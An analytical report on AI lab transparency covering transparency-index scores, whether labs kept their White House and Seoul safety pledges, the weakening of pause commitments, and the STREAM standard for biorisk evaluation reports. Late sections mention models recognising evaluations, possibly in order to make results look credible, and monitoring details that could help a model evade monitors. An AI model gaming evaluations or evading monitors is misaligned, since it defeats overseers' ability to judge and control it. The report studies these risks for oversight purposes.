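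The six companies scored in all three editions averaged about 36 in 2023 and 43 in 2025. AI21 Labs gained 41 points and Amazon 27, while OpenAI lost 13 and Meta 23. Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places among the six to the bottom two.

### What writing a report is worth

Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, against 25 for the others. Companies that write their own reports can reveal things the researchers could never find, such as how they organise the teams that build their models. For 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote reports earned a point. The companies that declined may also be more secretive in general. To check this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log or downloadable weights, where writing a report should bring no advantage. The companies that wrote reports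 still did better, meeting an average of 4.6 of the six, against 3.5 for the others. This gap is proportionally much smaller than the overall one, so both explanations are probably partly true.

Other comparisons between groups need the same caution. With only 13 companies, a single outlier can produce a pattern, and IBM's score is a very large outlier. The averages below are calculated from the published scores.

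| Groups compared | Average scores | Averages without IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight flagship model / closed | 50 / 35 | 39 / 35 |
| Sells mainly to businesses / to businesses and consumers | 68 / 30 | 59 / 30 |
| Signed the EU Code of Practice, at least in part / did not | 45 / 34 | 38 / 34 |
| Frontier Model Forum member / not a member | 38 / 42 | 38 / 35 |
| Wrote its own report / did not | 54 / 25 | 47 / 25 |

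Without IBM, the advantage of open-weight developers nearly disappears. IBM and AI21 Labs are open-weight developers with high scores, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta average only 30, so a company that releases its weights may reveal little else. Excluding IBM also shrinks the gap between signatories of the EU Code and other companies to about four points. Wan and colleagues doubt that the code affected these scores, because it came out midway through their work.

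Leaving out IBM reverses the comparison for the Frontier Model Forum. The forum's five scored members resemble one another in some ways. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Anthropic earned all but two of the points that OpenAI did. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members disclose.

Only the gaps for business customers and for writing a report remain large, and they overlap because all four companies that sell mainly to businesses also wrote their own reports. Those four averaged 68, while Google, Meta and OpenAI also wrote reports but averaged 36, so the effort of reporting doesn't explain the four companies' whole lead. The companies that didn't write reports, none of which sells mainly to businesses, averaged 25. The usual comparison of 25 with 54, the average for all companies that wrote reports,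 therefore probably overstates what a company gains by writing one.

A company's score in the index reflects both how open it is and how much effort it put into working with the researchers. The average gain during the reply period was 9.7 points, more than the nine repeat companies lost on average since 2024. A difference of a few points, such as the one between Google and Amazon, therefore shouldn't be given much weight. EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, made a more basic objection, that the first edition measured how well companies document a commercial product rather than how transparent a model is. The 2025 edition covers only companies, but the criticism still has some force, because a developer that published all its data and code could lose many downstream points if it had no customers to report on.

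The score's dependence on effort also helps the index work as an incentive. A company can gain points by cooperating only if it publishes something, and the public then has that information regardless of how meaningful the score is. When the researchers first asked for reports in 2024, every company they had also scored in 2023 disclosed something new. New disclosures earned AI21 Labs, Writer and the German developer Aleph Alpha roughly half their points. Some disclosures were modest, such as clarifications that a company hadn't used human labour to create training data. Others were more useful, such as the first training compute figures that several companies had published. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their models from theft, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of those disclosures.

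Companies that want a reputation for openness respond most strongly to the index. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, for example, points out that IBM finished 23 points ahead of the next company. IBM also followed the format of the researchers' sample answers almost throughout its report. That makes the answers easy to compare, but other companies could learn to do the same without becoming more open about matters the indicators don't cover.

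The index puts less pressure on a company that is willing not to take part. Microsoft took part in 2024 but declined in 2025 and has no score for that year. xAI also wrote no report, but the researchers scored it anyway and it tied for last place. Refusing hurts a company only if the researchers score it without its own report, which they did for six of the sixteen companies that hadn't agreed to write one.

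### Searching with an AI agent, and conflicts of interest

Compiling a report by hand takes weeks, and outsiders easily miss things. For the six companies without reports of their own, Wan and colleagues also used an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4. For each indicator, the agent ran up to ten searches of the company's own sites, read any technical documents it found and proposed an answer with evidence.

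On average, the agent missed information the researchers had found for eight indicators per company, and it found additional information for 13. It did best on downstream questions, where the facts are scattered across policy pages and product documentation. The researchers did better on upstream questions, which usually require close reading of a few technical papers. The agent also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, so people had to check everything it found, and they decided all the scores.

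This result suggests that the 2023 scores, which relied on manual searches alone, may have been somewhat too low. The more thorough search for the six companies in 2025 is also another difference between the editions. Anthropic was one of the six, so its own model helped gather evidence about the company, though the researchers reviewed what the agent found.

The researchers have their own ties to the companies. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025, two months before publication. According to the paper, the team had finalised all scores by then, he took no further part, and his colleague Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions. The published timeline doesn't show whether scoring ended before he joined Google, because it lists the final scoring, writing and release together under September to December. Google's score fell six points to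 near the mean, which gives no obvious sign of favouritism.

Bommasani helped write the EU Code of Practice, and the Stanford centres behind the index have partnerships with Google and with IBM, the top scorer. Wan and colleagues disclose these connections and say the partnerships did not affect the results. The team publishes the reports for all 13 companies in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), so readers can partly check this by comparing each answer with the rule for awarding its point.

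## Checking pledges against conduct

Researchers judge every company in the transparency index by questions they chose, so a company can fairly object that it never agreed to answer them. It can't make that objection about a pledge it signed, which is why researchers and campaigners have compared what labs promised with what they did. Most pledges, however, are too loosely worded to check as they stand.

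### Turning a pledge into a list

The usual method is to split the pledge into separate actions, decide what public evidence would show that each was done, and look for that evidence company by company. An early exercise of this kind dates from October 2023, when the UK government published "Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety", a list of 42 recommended practices, and six companies published their own policies the same day. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues had 15 researchers score each policy from 0 to 2 on every practice. Anthropic scored highest, at 82%, and Meta lowest, at 48%. The researchers suspected that the wording of one practice, conducting research to advance AI safety, was too broad because all six companies met it. The results are now mainly of historical interest, since the companies had never promised to follow the 42 practices and the scorers did not assess conduct.

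The same suspicion applies to the commitments that the White House had obtained that summer. Seven companies signed in July 2023 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), eight more in September, and Apple a year later. They made eight commitments:

- to red-team their models, using both staff and outsiders;
- to share information about risks with governments and one another;
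- to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it;
- to reward outsiders who report weaknesses;
- to make AI-generated audio and images identifiable;
- to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do;
- to study risks to society;
- to help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies said they intended to keep to these until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

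Wang and colleagues, including Klyman and Bommasani of the transparency index, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They took the wording of each indicator from the pledge and added their own rule for what would satisfy it.

| What the companies promised | What earned the point | Who earned it |
|---|---|---|
| To keep weights in a suitably secure environment | Controls that protect the weights specifically, beyond general cybersecurity | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
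| To run a programme that detects threats from insiders | A programme that covers the company's models or AI services | Anthropic |
| To limit access to staff whose jobs require it | Access rules for the weights, since rules for data or code did not count | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, compared with 89.4% in the 2025 transparency index, and attributed much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the pledges. All the researchers then settled the disputed scores through discussion.

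The rules were often strict. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them because it gave no evidence that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Amazon lost the point for covering all the listed risks because the researchers found no sign that it tested for self-replication or for the effects of connecting a model to other systems and tools. Anthropic earned that point although the published reason mentions neither risk, but the researchers credited it elsewhere with evaluating autonomous replication. Another team could reasonably have scored some of these cases differently.

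### How the companies scored

The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with 13%. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI. Microsoft and OpenAI had launched a $2 million fund for AI education, but the researchers judged that it covered only what AI can do, not its nature, limitations and impact.

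The average somewhat overstates the companies' performance. Fourteen companies got full marks for making AI-generated audio and images identifiable, several because they made no models that produce either. Without that commitment, the overall average would be about 47%. All 16 companies also earned a point for belonging to a forum on AI safety standards because they were members of a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute.

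Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies 41%. These are largely the same finding, because the forum's members were also six of the seven original signatories. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37%, so early signing does not seem to explain much by itself. Forum membership also earned points directly on two indicators about sharing information, but these could account for at most seven of the roughly 33 percentage points between members and non-members. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better, in which case those companies may have promised what they were already doing.

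### What a zero means

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% across sixteen companies. Eleven scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and Amazon and Google each met one, so these five averaged about 53%.

Palantir's zero, one of the eleven, is doubtful. Palantir builds systems on other companies' models, and the researchers give it full marks by default in their detailed tables because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. With full marks for Palantir, the average is 23% and only ten companies score zero. Neither score is satisfactory, because a company can't keep or break a promise about something it doesn't have. Leaving Palantir out gives an average of about 18%.

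The other companies that scored zero may protect their weights without disclosing how, since those details could help thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so a company can evidently say something about its security without giving much away. The problem is worse for sharing information with governments, because a company that did so only confidentially would have scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point, through their published agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

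A point doesn't prove that a company kept its promise either, because the researchers credited any constructive step, even when the same company did something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores are best read as a measure of how much evidence each company has published that it took some action on its pledges.

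Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments for much of this uncertainty. The companies made their promises in public, but nobody set up a way to monitor them or report the results publicly. The same text went to companies that train models and companies that mostly don't, and none of the commitments specified how much action was enough. It was also unclear which models were covered. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than any then available, while the September version applied to models more powerful than the company's own best.

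This left companies free to judge themselves, and some did so generously. Meta claimed that publishing material about its models met the commitment on sharing information, but the researchers counted this as public reporting. Salesforce pointed to its bug bounty programme without saying whether it covered the company's AI systems. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state what evidence would show completion, assign duties according to each company's role, and require a public report, perhaps six months after signing. They would also have companies explain what they changed because of the pledge, since a company could otherwise score perfectly by doing only what it would have done without signing.

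### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 improved on the White House text in one respect, because anyone can check whether a signatory published its safety framework by the February 2025 deadline.

The rest of AGORA's copy of the text is more demanding but harder to check. Signatories promised to define thresholds at which risks would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and say how they would keep risks below them. In the extreme case where they could not keep risks below the thresholds, they would not develop or deploy the model. They also promised to be open about how they carried this out and to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders took part in assessing risks.

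According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, ten of the 16 original signatories had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese developer Zhipu had not. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, but METR lists neither as a published framework for severe risks. Of the four companies that joined later, Magic and Nvidia had published a framework, while the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax had not.

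The pledge did not prompt all ten frameworks. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the summit. In Seoul, these companies promised to continue what they were already doing. The pledge more plausibly influenced Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which, like Cohere, published as the deadline arrived.

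### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation that a lab broke the Seoul commitments concerns the missing report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 and offered it to all its free users within days. On 3 April its head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was "experimental", and that Google had already run safety tests. Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after release. On 28 April it added a 17-page document that gave results of specific evaluations and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

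In August, 63 British parliamentarians signed PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind. PauseAI campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. The letter accuses the company of failing to honour the Seoul commitments and argues that a model counts as deployed once anyone can use it, whatever the company calls it. The signatories asked Google to adopt that definition, set a timetable for its safety reports, and name the government agencies and other outside parties that test each model.

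Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5. It told TIME that the institute, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had received Gemini 2.5. The institute received it only after the public release.

The Seoul text supports part of the complaint. It sets no deadline for reporting on a model, so a report three or five weeks late doesn't clearly break it. It also doesn't require a government to test a model before release, because companies need only consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google may well have kept its promise to assess the model before deployment, since it says it ran its tests beforehand and nobody has shown otherwise.

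Google's conduct is harder to reconcile with the promise to explain how outsiders take part. The company did not answer when Fortune asked in April whether the British institute had been involved, and it gave TIME the names only five months after release. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* calls this an explicit violation. That is somewhat too strong, because the commitment does not clearly require an explanation for each model, but Google's April documents did not include the information the commitment was meant to reveal.

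Google's White House pledge was more specific. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) noted that the company had agreed to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the current state of the art, and that Google itself advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as leading common benchmarks. But this pledge also had no deadline, which let Google argue that a report was still on its way.

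Other labs did much the same. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. PauseAI UK's director told TIME that his group had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), OpenAI also declined to publish a report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". When a pledge covers only frontier models and the company defines the deployment date, a lab can judge much of its own compliance.

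### When the pledge itself changes

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it, and several labs have rewritten their promises to pause. Anthropic's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company defined levels of capability, each with required safeguards, and committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

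Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders review, and it presents part of the policy as recommendations for the industry. An appendix covers its commitments in relation to competitors. The company no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over them.

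OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made their promises depend partly on competitors. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, barred further development of any model whose risk remained above "high" after safeguards. The April 2025 version still required safeguards on "Critical" models during development, but it let OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

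Google DeepMind's promise was looser from the start. In May 2024 it said that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, it would pause deployment or development, or take other precautions. In February 2025 it added that whether it adopted these measures might depend on whether other developers did the same. Meta's February 2025 framework committed it to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" threshold if it could not reduce the risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) names Meta and the other three as companies that have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

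The companies' main defence is that one lab's restraint achieves little if its rivals carry on. An Anthropic executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" when "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and a board member wrote in favour of more flexible responses than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Anthropic also cited the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. The argument has some force, because the public may be no safer if a careful lab pauses and a careless one takes its place at the frontier.

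The institute's reviewers called the changes a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks. They are not neutral observers, since the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and its reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. But the objection doesn't depend on their views about how dangerous AI is. One commenter in the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that Anthropic could have made its pledge conditional on other companies from the beginning, and called the move from an unconditional promise to a conditional one a "massive" change. The blogger Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the matter closely consider the old commitment broken.

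Whether a revised promise counts as kept depends partly on whether the company had already reached the point at which it was supposed to act. A lab that meets the conditions for a pause and then deletes the requirement has effectively broken its promise. None of the critics' evidence here establishes that Anthropic had done this by February 2026. Anthropic announced the change and gave reasons, and the Seoul text expressly says signatories' approaches "may evolve" if they explain why in public. But the text also commits signatories not to develop or deploy a model whose risks cannot be kept below the thresholds, with no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful. A lab that intends to proceed in that situation can claim to have followed the procedure for changing its approach, but it is hard to see how it could claim to be keeping the original promise.

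Competition was also the most predictable reason to want to abandon a pause. A promise to stop is useful mainly because it binds a company when stopping is expensive. If the company can withdraw the promise because stopping is expensive, governments and customers should treat it as a statement of what the company currently intends. It is probably fairest to say that Anthropic withdrew its old pledge, which is less serious than breaking it but should not earn the same credit as keeping it.

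Most scoring methods do not capture when a company weakens its own policy. If a researcher compares the company's conduct with its current policy, the company will look as compliant as it did before the change, and perhaps more so. To detect the difference, the researcher has to score the company against the version in force when it made the promise. This is laborious because labs revise these documents often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

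## Checking evaluation reports item by item

A lab's promise to add safeguards or to pause usually takes effect when a model is found to have crossed a capability threshold, and that finding depends largely on the lab's own tests. Most outsiders can judge the finding only from the model report. If the report says only that "the model scored below the threshold", they can't tell how difficult the test was, whether the lab tested the version it later released, or how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities (called elicitation). The score also means little without scores from people who took the same test, and readers have to guess how it affected the decision to release.

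A single detail of how a test was run can change what its result means. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored 59%, the same as the older o1, on a version with one correct answer per question. When SecureBio later required both models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35% (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*). The easier format had probably hidden an improvement. OpenAI did not conceal this, since it named the format and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards, but few readers could have known that the format mattered.

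A score also depends partly on chance. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On other questions of the same kind, its score could plausibly fall between 74% and 89%. A threshold of 85% would lie inside that range, so reporting only that the model scored "below the threshold" would hide this uncertainty.

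### The STREAM standard

The transparency index gives a lab a point for publishing a risk evaluation. A reader needs a more detailed list to check whether anyone could assess that evaluation, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides one. Its first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. McCaslin and colleagues do not consider it sufficient for red-teaming or for uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with a model's help.

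Luca Righetti, one of the researchers, had already written a checklist for analysing evaluation reports. The three lead authors expanded it separately, merged their drafts and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then used a near-final version to score two real model reports, and the researchers clarified the wording in response.

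The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. Normally no more than 23 apply to one benchmark, because some are alternatives. For example, a lab describes either its human graders or its automated grader. Each criterion has a minimum, which earns half a point, and further requirements for a full point. For the criterion on thresholds, the lab must at least say whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability in question. To earn the full point, it must also give the score ranges, justify them, and say whether it set them before or after the test.

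Information counts only if it appears in the model report, even if the lab or the test's creators have published it elsewhere. A lab can leave out sensitive details without losing credit if it confirms that an independent body has seen them and includes a statement from that body. Companies can use a three-page template to fill in the items in order, and McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough for many items.

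Suppose a lab tests whether its model can give beginners professional-level help with failed loaves of bread, and reports only this: "The model scored 58% on our baking test, below our threshold of 60%." The example uses bread in place of weapons. The table rewrites the lab's report to meet the standard.

| STREAM group | What the fuller report states |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The concern is that untrained home bakers could get professional-level diagnoses of failed loaves. Diagnosis is the step they find hardest, but the test can't show whether they could act on the advice. Before testing, the lab decided that a score clearly below 60%, the professionals' average, would rule the ability out, and that a higher score would be weak evidence for it. A typical question is why a loaf collapsed after six hours in a warm kitchen; the answer is that it rose for too long. |
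| Test construction, grading and scoring | The lab drew 120 short-answer questions at random from a pool of 200, each worth one point. Two bakers wrote the answer key and a third checked it. An unmodified, named AI model graded each answer against the key, using a prompt that the lab prints. It agreed with a human grader on 94 of 100 sampled answers. |
| Model elicitation | The lab tested the exact version it released, with safeguards switched off. The model could search the web and had one attempt per question, with no limit on reasoning. The lab tried five prompts on practice questions and prints the best one. |
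| Model performance | The average over ten runs was 58% and the best run 62%. The 95% confidence interval is 49% to 67%. Without web search the average was 51%. |
| Baseline performance | Twelve bakers with at least five years' experience, recruited through a trade association, averaged 60%. Each had an hour to answer 30 of the 120 questions, with web access and a bonus for correct answers. |
| Results interpretation | The lab can't rule the ability out. It had registered in advance that only an interval wholly below 60% would do so. It expects its next model to score about 65%. Staff had nine days to consider the results before release, and one of three reviewers thought the questions too easy to support any conclusion. |

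The original sentence was accurate, but it suggested that the model lacked the ability. The fuller report shows that the lab doesn't know.

### Three model reports from 2025

In October 2025 Reed and colleagues, who had all helped write STREAM, published their comparison of three model reports from that spring: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4, and a late June version of Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or had reported too little about their chemical and biological tests to allow a comparison.

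Two of the three researchers scored most benchmarks independently, though only one made the first assessment of Google's. All three then discussed every score and settled a few by majority vote. Before finalising the results, they sent them to each company's safety team and considered any objections.

OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures, and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. For their best-documented benchmarks, Anthropic at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria and Google 5 of 19. These counts treat partly met criteria as fully met, so they overstate how completely the companies met them.

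The companies would have done much better if they had copied one another's best reporting practices. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one of the three reports, and another eight were partly met. Google gave confidence intervals for its VCT results but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. OpenAI clearly explained that it had changed ProtocolQA from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, and Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark.

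The most important omission was Google's lack of human scores for comparison. Google's chart showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro did somewhat better than earlier Gemini models, but readers couldn't tell whether that was worrying. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores that other researchers had published. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken the harder version of VCT, but it still gives a very different impression from Google's chart.

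None of the companies met the remaining seven criteria. None gave an example question for any benchmark. This was a particular problem for Anthropic's private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, because readers couldn't tell whether they tested factual recall or planning. None described elicitation in full, so a low score could have reflected weak prompting. And none said what combination of results would have changed its conclusion about the model's risk. Anthropic came closest by giving individual thresholds, but it didn't explain how it would combine them.

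Reed and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could score some items differently and that three reports can't represent the industry. They had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, although OpenAI's biological-risk section for o3 was substantially shorter than those for o1 and o3-mini.

Labs have since replaced all three models. No lab is known to have claimed in a 2026 model report that it followed STREAM or a later version of it, but some reports cover the same points. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) separates results for the model itself, for a version without safety training, and for the product people use. It also describes the elicitation, gives 95% confidence intervals, and names the two posts whose holders made the key decisions about risk thresholds. According to the Future of Life Institute's table *Indicator Dangerous Capability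 Evaluations* (2025), an Anthropic system card gives details of the test setup, human baselines and thresholds.

Outside testers also report many of these details. SecureBio tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It reported the dates of access and said that OpenAI had switched off its biological content filters. It also reported that VCT has 322 questions and that GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3 points, over at least ten runs. That margin probably covers only the variation between runs. If it also allowed for the choice of questions, as the Canadian guidance recommends, it would be more than five points either way. A report can therefore include an item that a standard requires and still leave readers too confident in the result.

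Labs may also choose newer documents with a wider scope over STREAM. NIST took comments until March 2026 on draft practices for automated benchmarks of any kind. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting template that includes uncertainty and, where a report makes forecasts, the conditions that would prove them wrong. By following these documents, a lab could adopt most of STREAM's contents without mentioning it.

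### What secrecy can excuse

Labs have reasons to leave some items out besides the risk of instructing attackers. Even a vague account of a biological test can draw attention to a possible weapon, and published test questions may end up in later models' training data.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information into three tiers by how risky it would be to share. The public tier contains the research question, general method, main findings and limitations of the study. The middle tier, for governments, trusted researchers and other developers, contains full threat models, detailed methods and techniques used to strengthen a model for testing. The most restricted tier, for only the developer and others who need the information, contains specific weaknesses, training data and private test sets. The right tier can depend on the result,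 so a lab might even withhold the name of a model with a dangerous flaw.

The tiers excuse some of the gaps in the 2025 reports but not all of them.

| What was missing | Where the forum places it | Does secrecy explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| An example question | Public, with hazardous details removed | No |
| Human scores (Google only) | Public where people took part in the test | No, as other researchers had already published them |
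| Full details of elicitation | Trusted experts | Largely, though a lab could publish the hours spent and the general approach |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | Not listed, though detailed interpretation goes to trusted experts | Only partly, as Anthropic published thresholds for single tests |

Elicitation is the hardest case. The forum notes that many experts want labs to publish details of their elicitation, but it did not find enough agreement to put them in the public tier. The STREAM exemption is a reasonable compromise, since an outside body could confirm that the testers made a serious effort while their methods stay private. The exemption doesn't help a lab that leaves the item out, because readers then can't tell whether anyone has checked.

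Some experts the forum consulted argue that a lab should disclose more when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the claim is right, the details are of little use to an attacker. Readers also need the details most in that case, because a low score can come from a weak test as well as from a harmless model. When a model crosses a threshold, the forum accepts that a lab may publish little more than the overall risk level. This is sensible for security, but outsiders then have to trust the lab about its most dangerous models unless an independent body has seen the evidence.

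### A full report of a weak test

McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can meet their standard even if the tests it describes are badly flawed, because the standard is meant to let readers find the flaws. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), by two researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies AI trends, examines the separate question of whether the tests measure the real danger. It covers eight labs. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek appeared to have published no such evaluations.

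The benchmarks were losing their value because models had come close to perfect scores on most of the public ones, often far above human experts. A low score on an easy test is good evidence that a model poses little added danger, but a high score is ambiguous, because making a weapon takes much more than answering questions. For example, ProtocolQA tests whether a model can find errors inserted into published laboratory procedures, but a real attacker could look up the correct procedure. OpenAI reports this test clearly, but that doesn't correct the flaw in its design.

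Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) much more informative because it covers practical knowledge that is hard to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. In June 2025, VCT was the only commonly used test that models had not largely mastered. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had become the second model in SecureBio's testing to outscore every expert who took it. Labs can therefore no longer use the expert baseline on VCT to argue that their best models are safe, even if they report the results in full.

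Labs described some tests too poorly for anyone to judge them. In one Anthropic trial, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, either with a model's help or with the internet alone. The internet group scored 25%, and Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that baseline, or 125%. If scores could not exceed 100%, no model could have reached the threshold. Anthropic didn't publish the range of possible scores, and Ho and Berg point out that publishing it would hardly help a terrorist. They accept that secrecy explains some omissions, but also suggest that labs have an incentive to test or report too little, because finding a danger brings extra safety work.

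Sceptics about AI-assisted weapons point out that making a pathogen takes hands-on skill, which people learn by practice, and equipment that is expensive and hard to buy unnoticed. Written tests barely assess either, and better documentation can't fix that. Ho and Berg think sceptics may overstate the importance of hands-on skill, and note that many people already have access to laboratories. They conclude that the evaluations provide no strong evidence that AI enables amateurs to build biological weapons, but do make the danger plausible enough to justify the stricter safeguards Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4.

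Later studies have not settled the matter. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a computer-based study in which AI models made 57 novices about four times as accurate. It also lists an Anthropic trial in a real laboratory that found no evidence of uplift, but the trial had only eight participants and could easily have missed a moderate effect. The contrast fits the sceptics' view that written tasks exaggerate the danger, though the laboratory evidence is still too limited to confirm it.

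A test can also be less reliable if the model recognises it. Muse Spark's output included remarks that it might be under evaluation in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks, compared with 2.0% on Meta's internal ones. Meta reports that the rate of such remarks was close to zero on its tests for dangerous capabilities, but it concedes that behavioural tests can't rule out that a model is strategic enough to make its results look credible. The first version of STREAM has no criterion on whether models recognise tests, so a lab could meet every item without mentioning the problem.

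### Models used only inside the company

STREAM applies to reports that labs publish when they release a model. A lab may use a model for months beforehand to write code, generate training data or test other models, and may never release it. Charnock and colleagues proposed a separate set of disclosures in April 2026 for models that do such work. They include models that are also on sale, because a public product can still have privileged access inside the company. Charnock and colleagues divide the information into four categories:

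- capabilities, such as how the model is related to public ones, its scores on tests of AI research skill, and its share of the computing power the company uses to run models internally;
- usage, such as the tasks it performs, how long it works without human direction, and how many of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews;
- safety mitigations, such as how the company monitors the model and whether it has tried to make the model fool its monitors;
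- governance, such as which uses the company forbids, who has access, and how it plans to respond to worrying behaviour.

Disclosing each category carries risks. If a lab reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, rivals could feel pushed to do the same. Details of monitoring could help attackers, or a model with goals of its own, evade it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that labs publish summaries and give the rest to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements. Labs could also delay publishing which family a model belongs to. Even private reporting carries a risk for the lab, since a regulator who learns that nobody reviews a model's changes may well object. The researchers reply that finding such problems early is in the company's own interest. That is true when the problem could cause an accident, but a lab that expects to be told to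 slow down may disagree.

Parts of the proposal have precedents. Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model before releasing it, and disclosed that staff using a preview version reported being four times as productive on average. Charnock and colleagues propose that labs publish benchmark scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first, because an internal model has no launch date to prompt a report.

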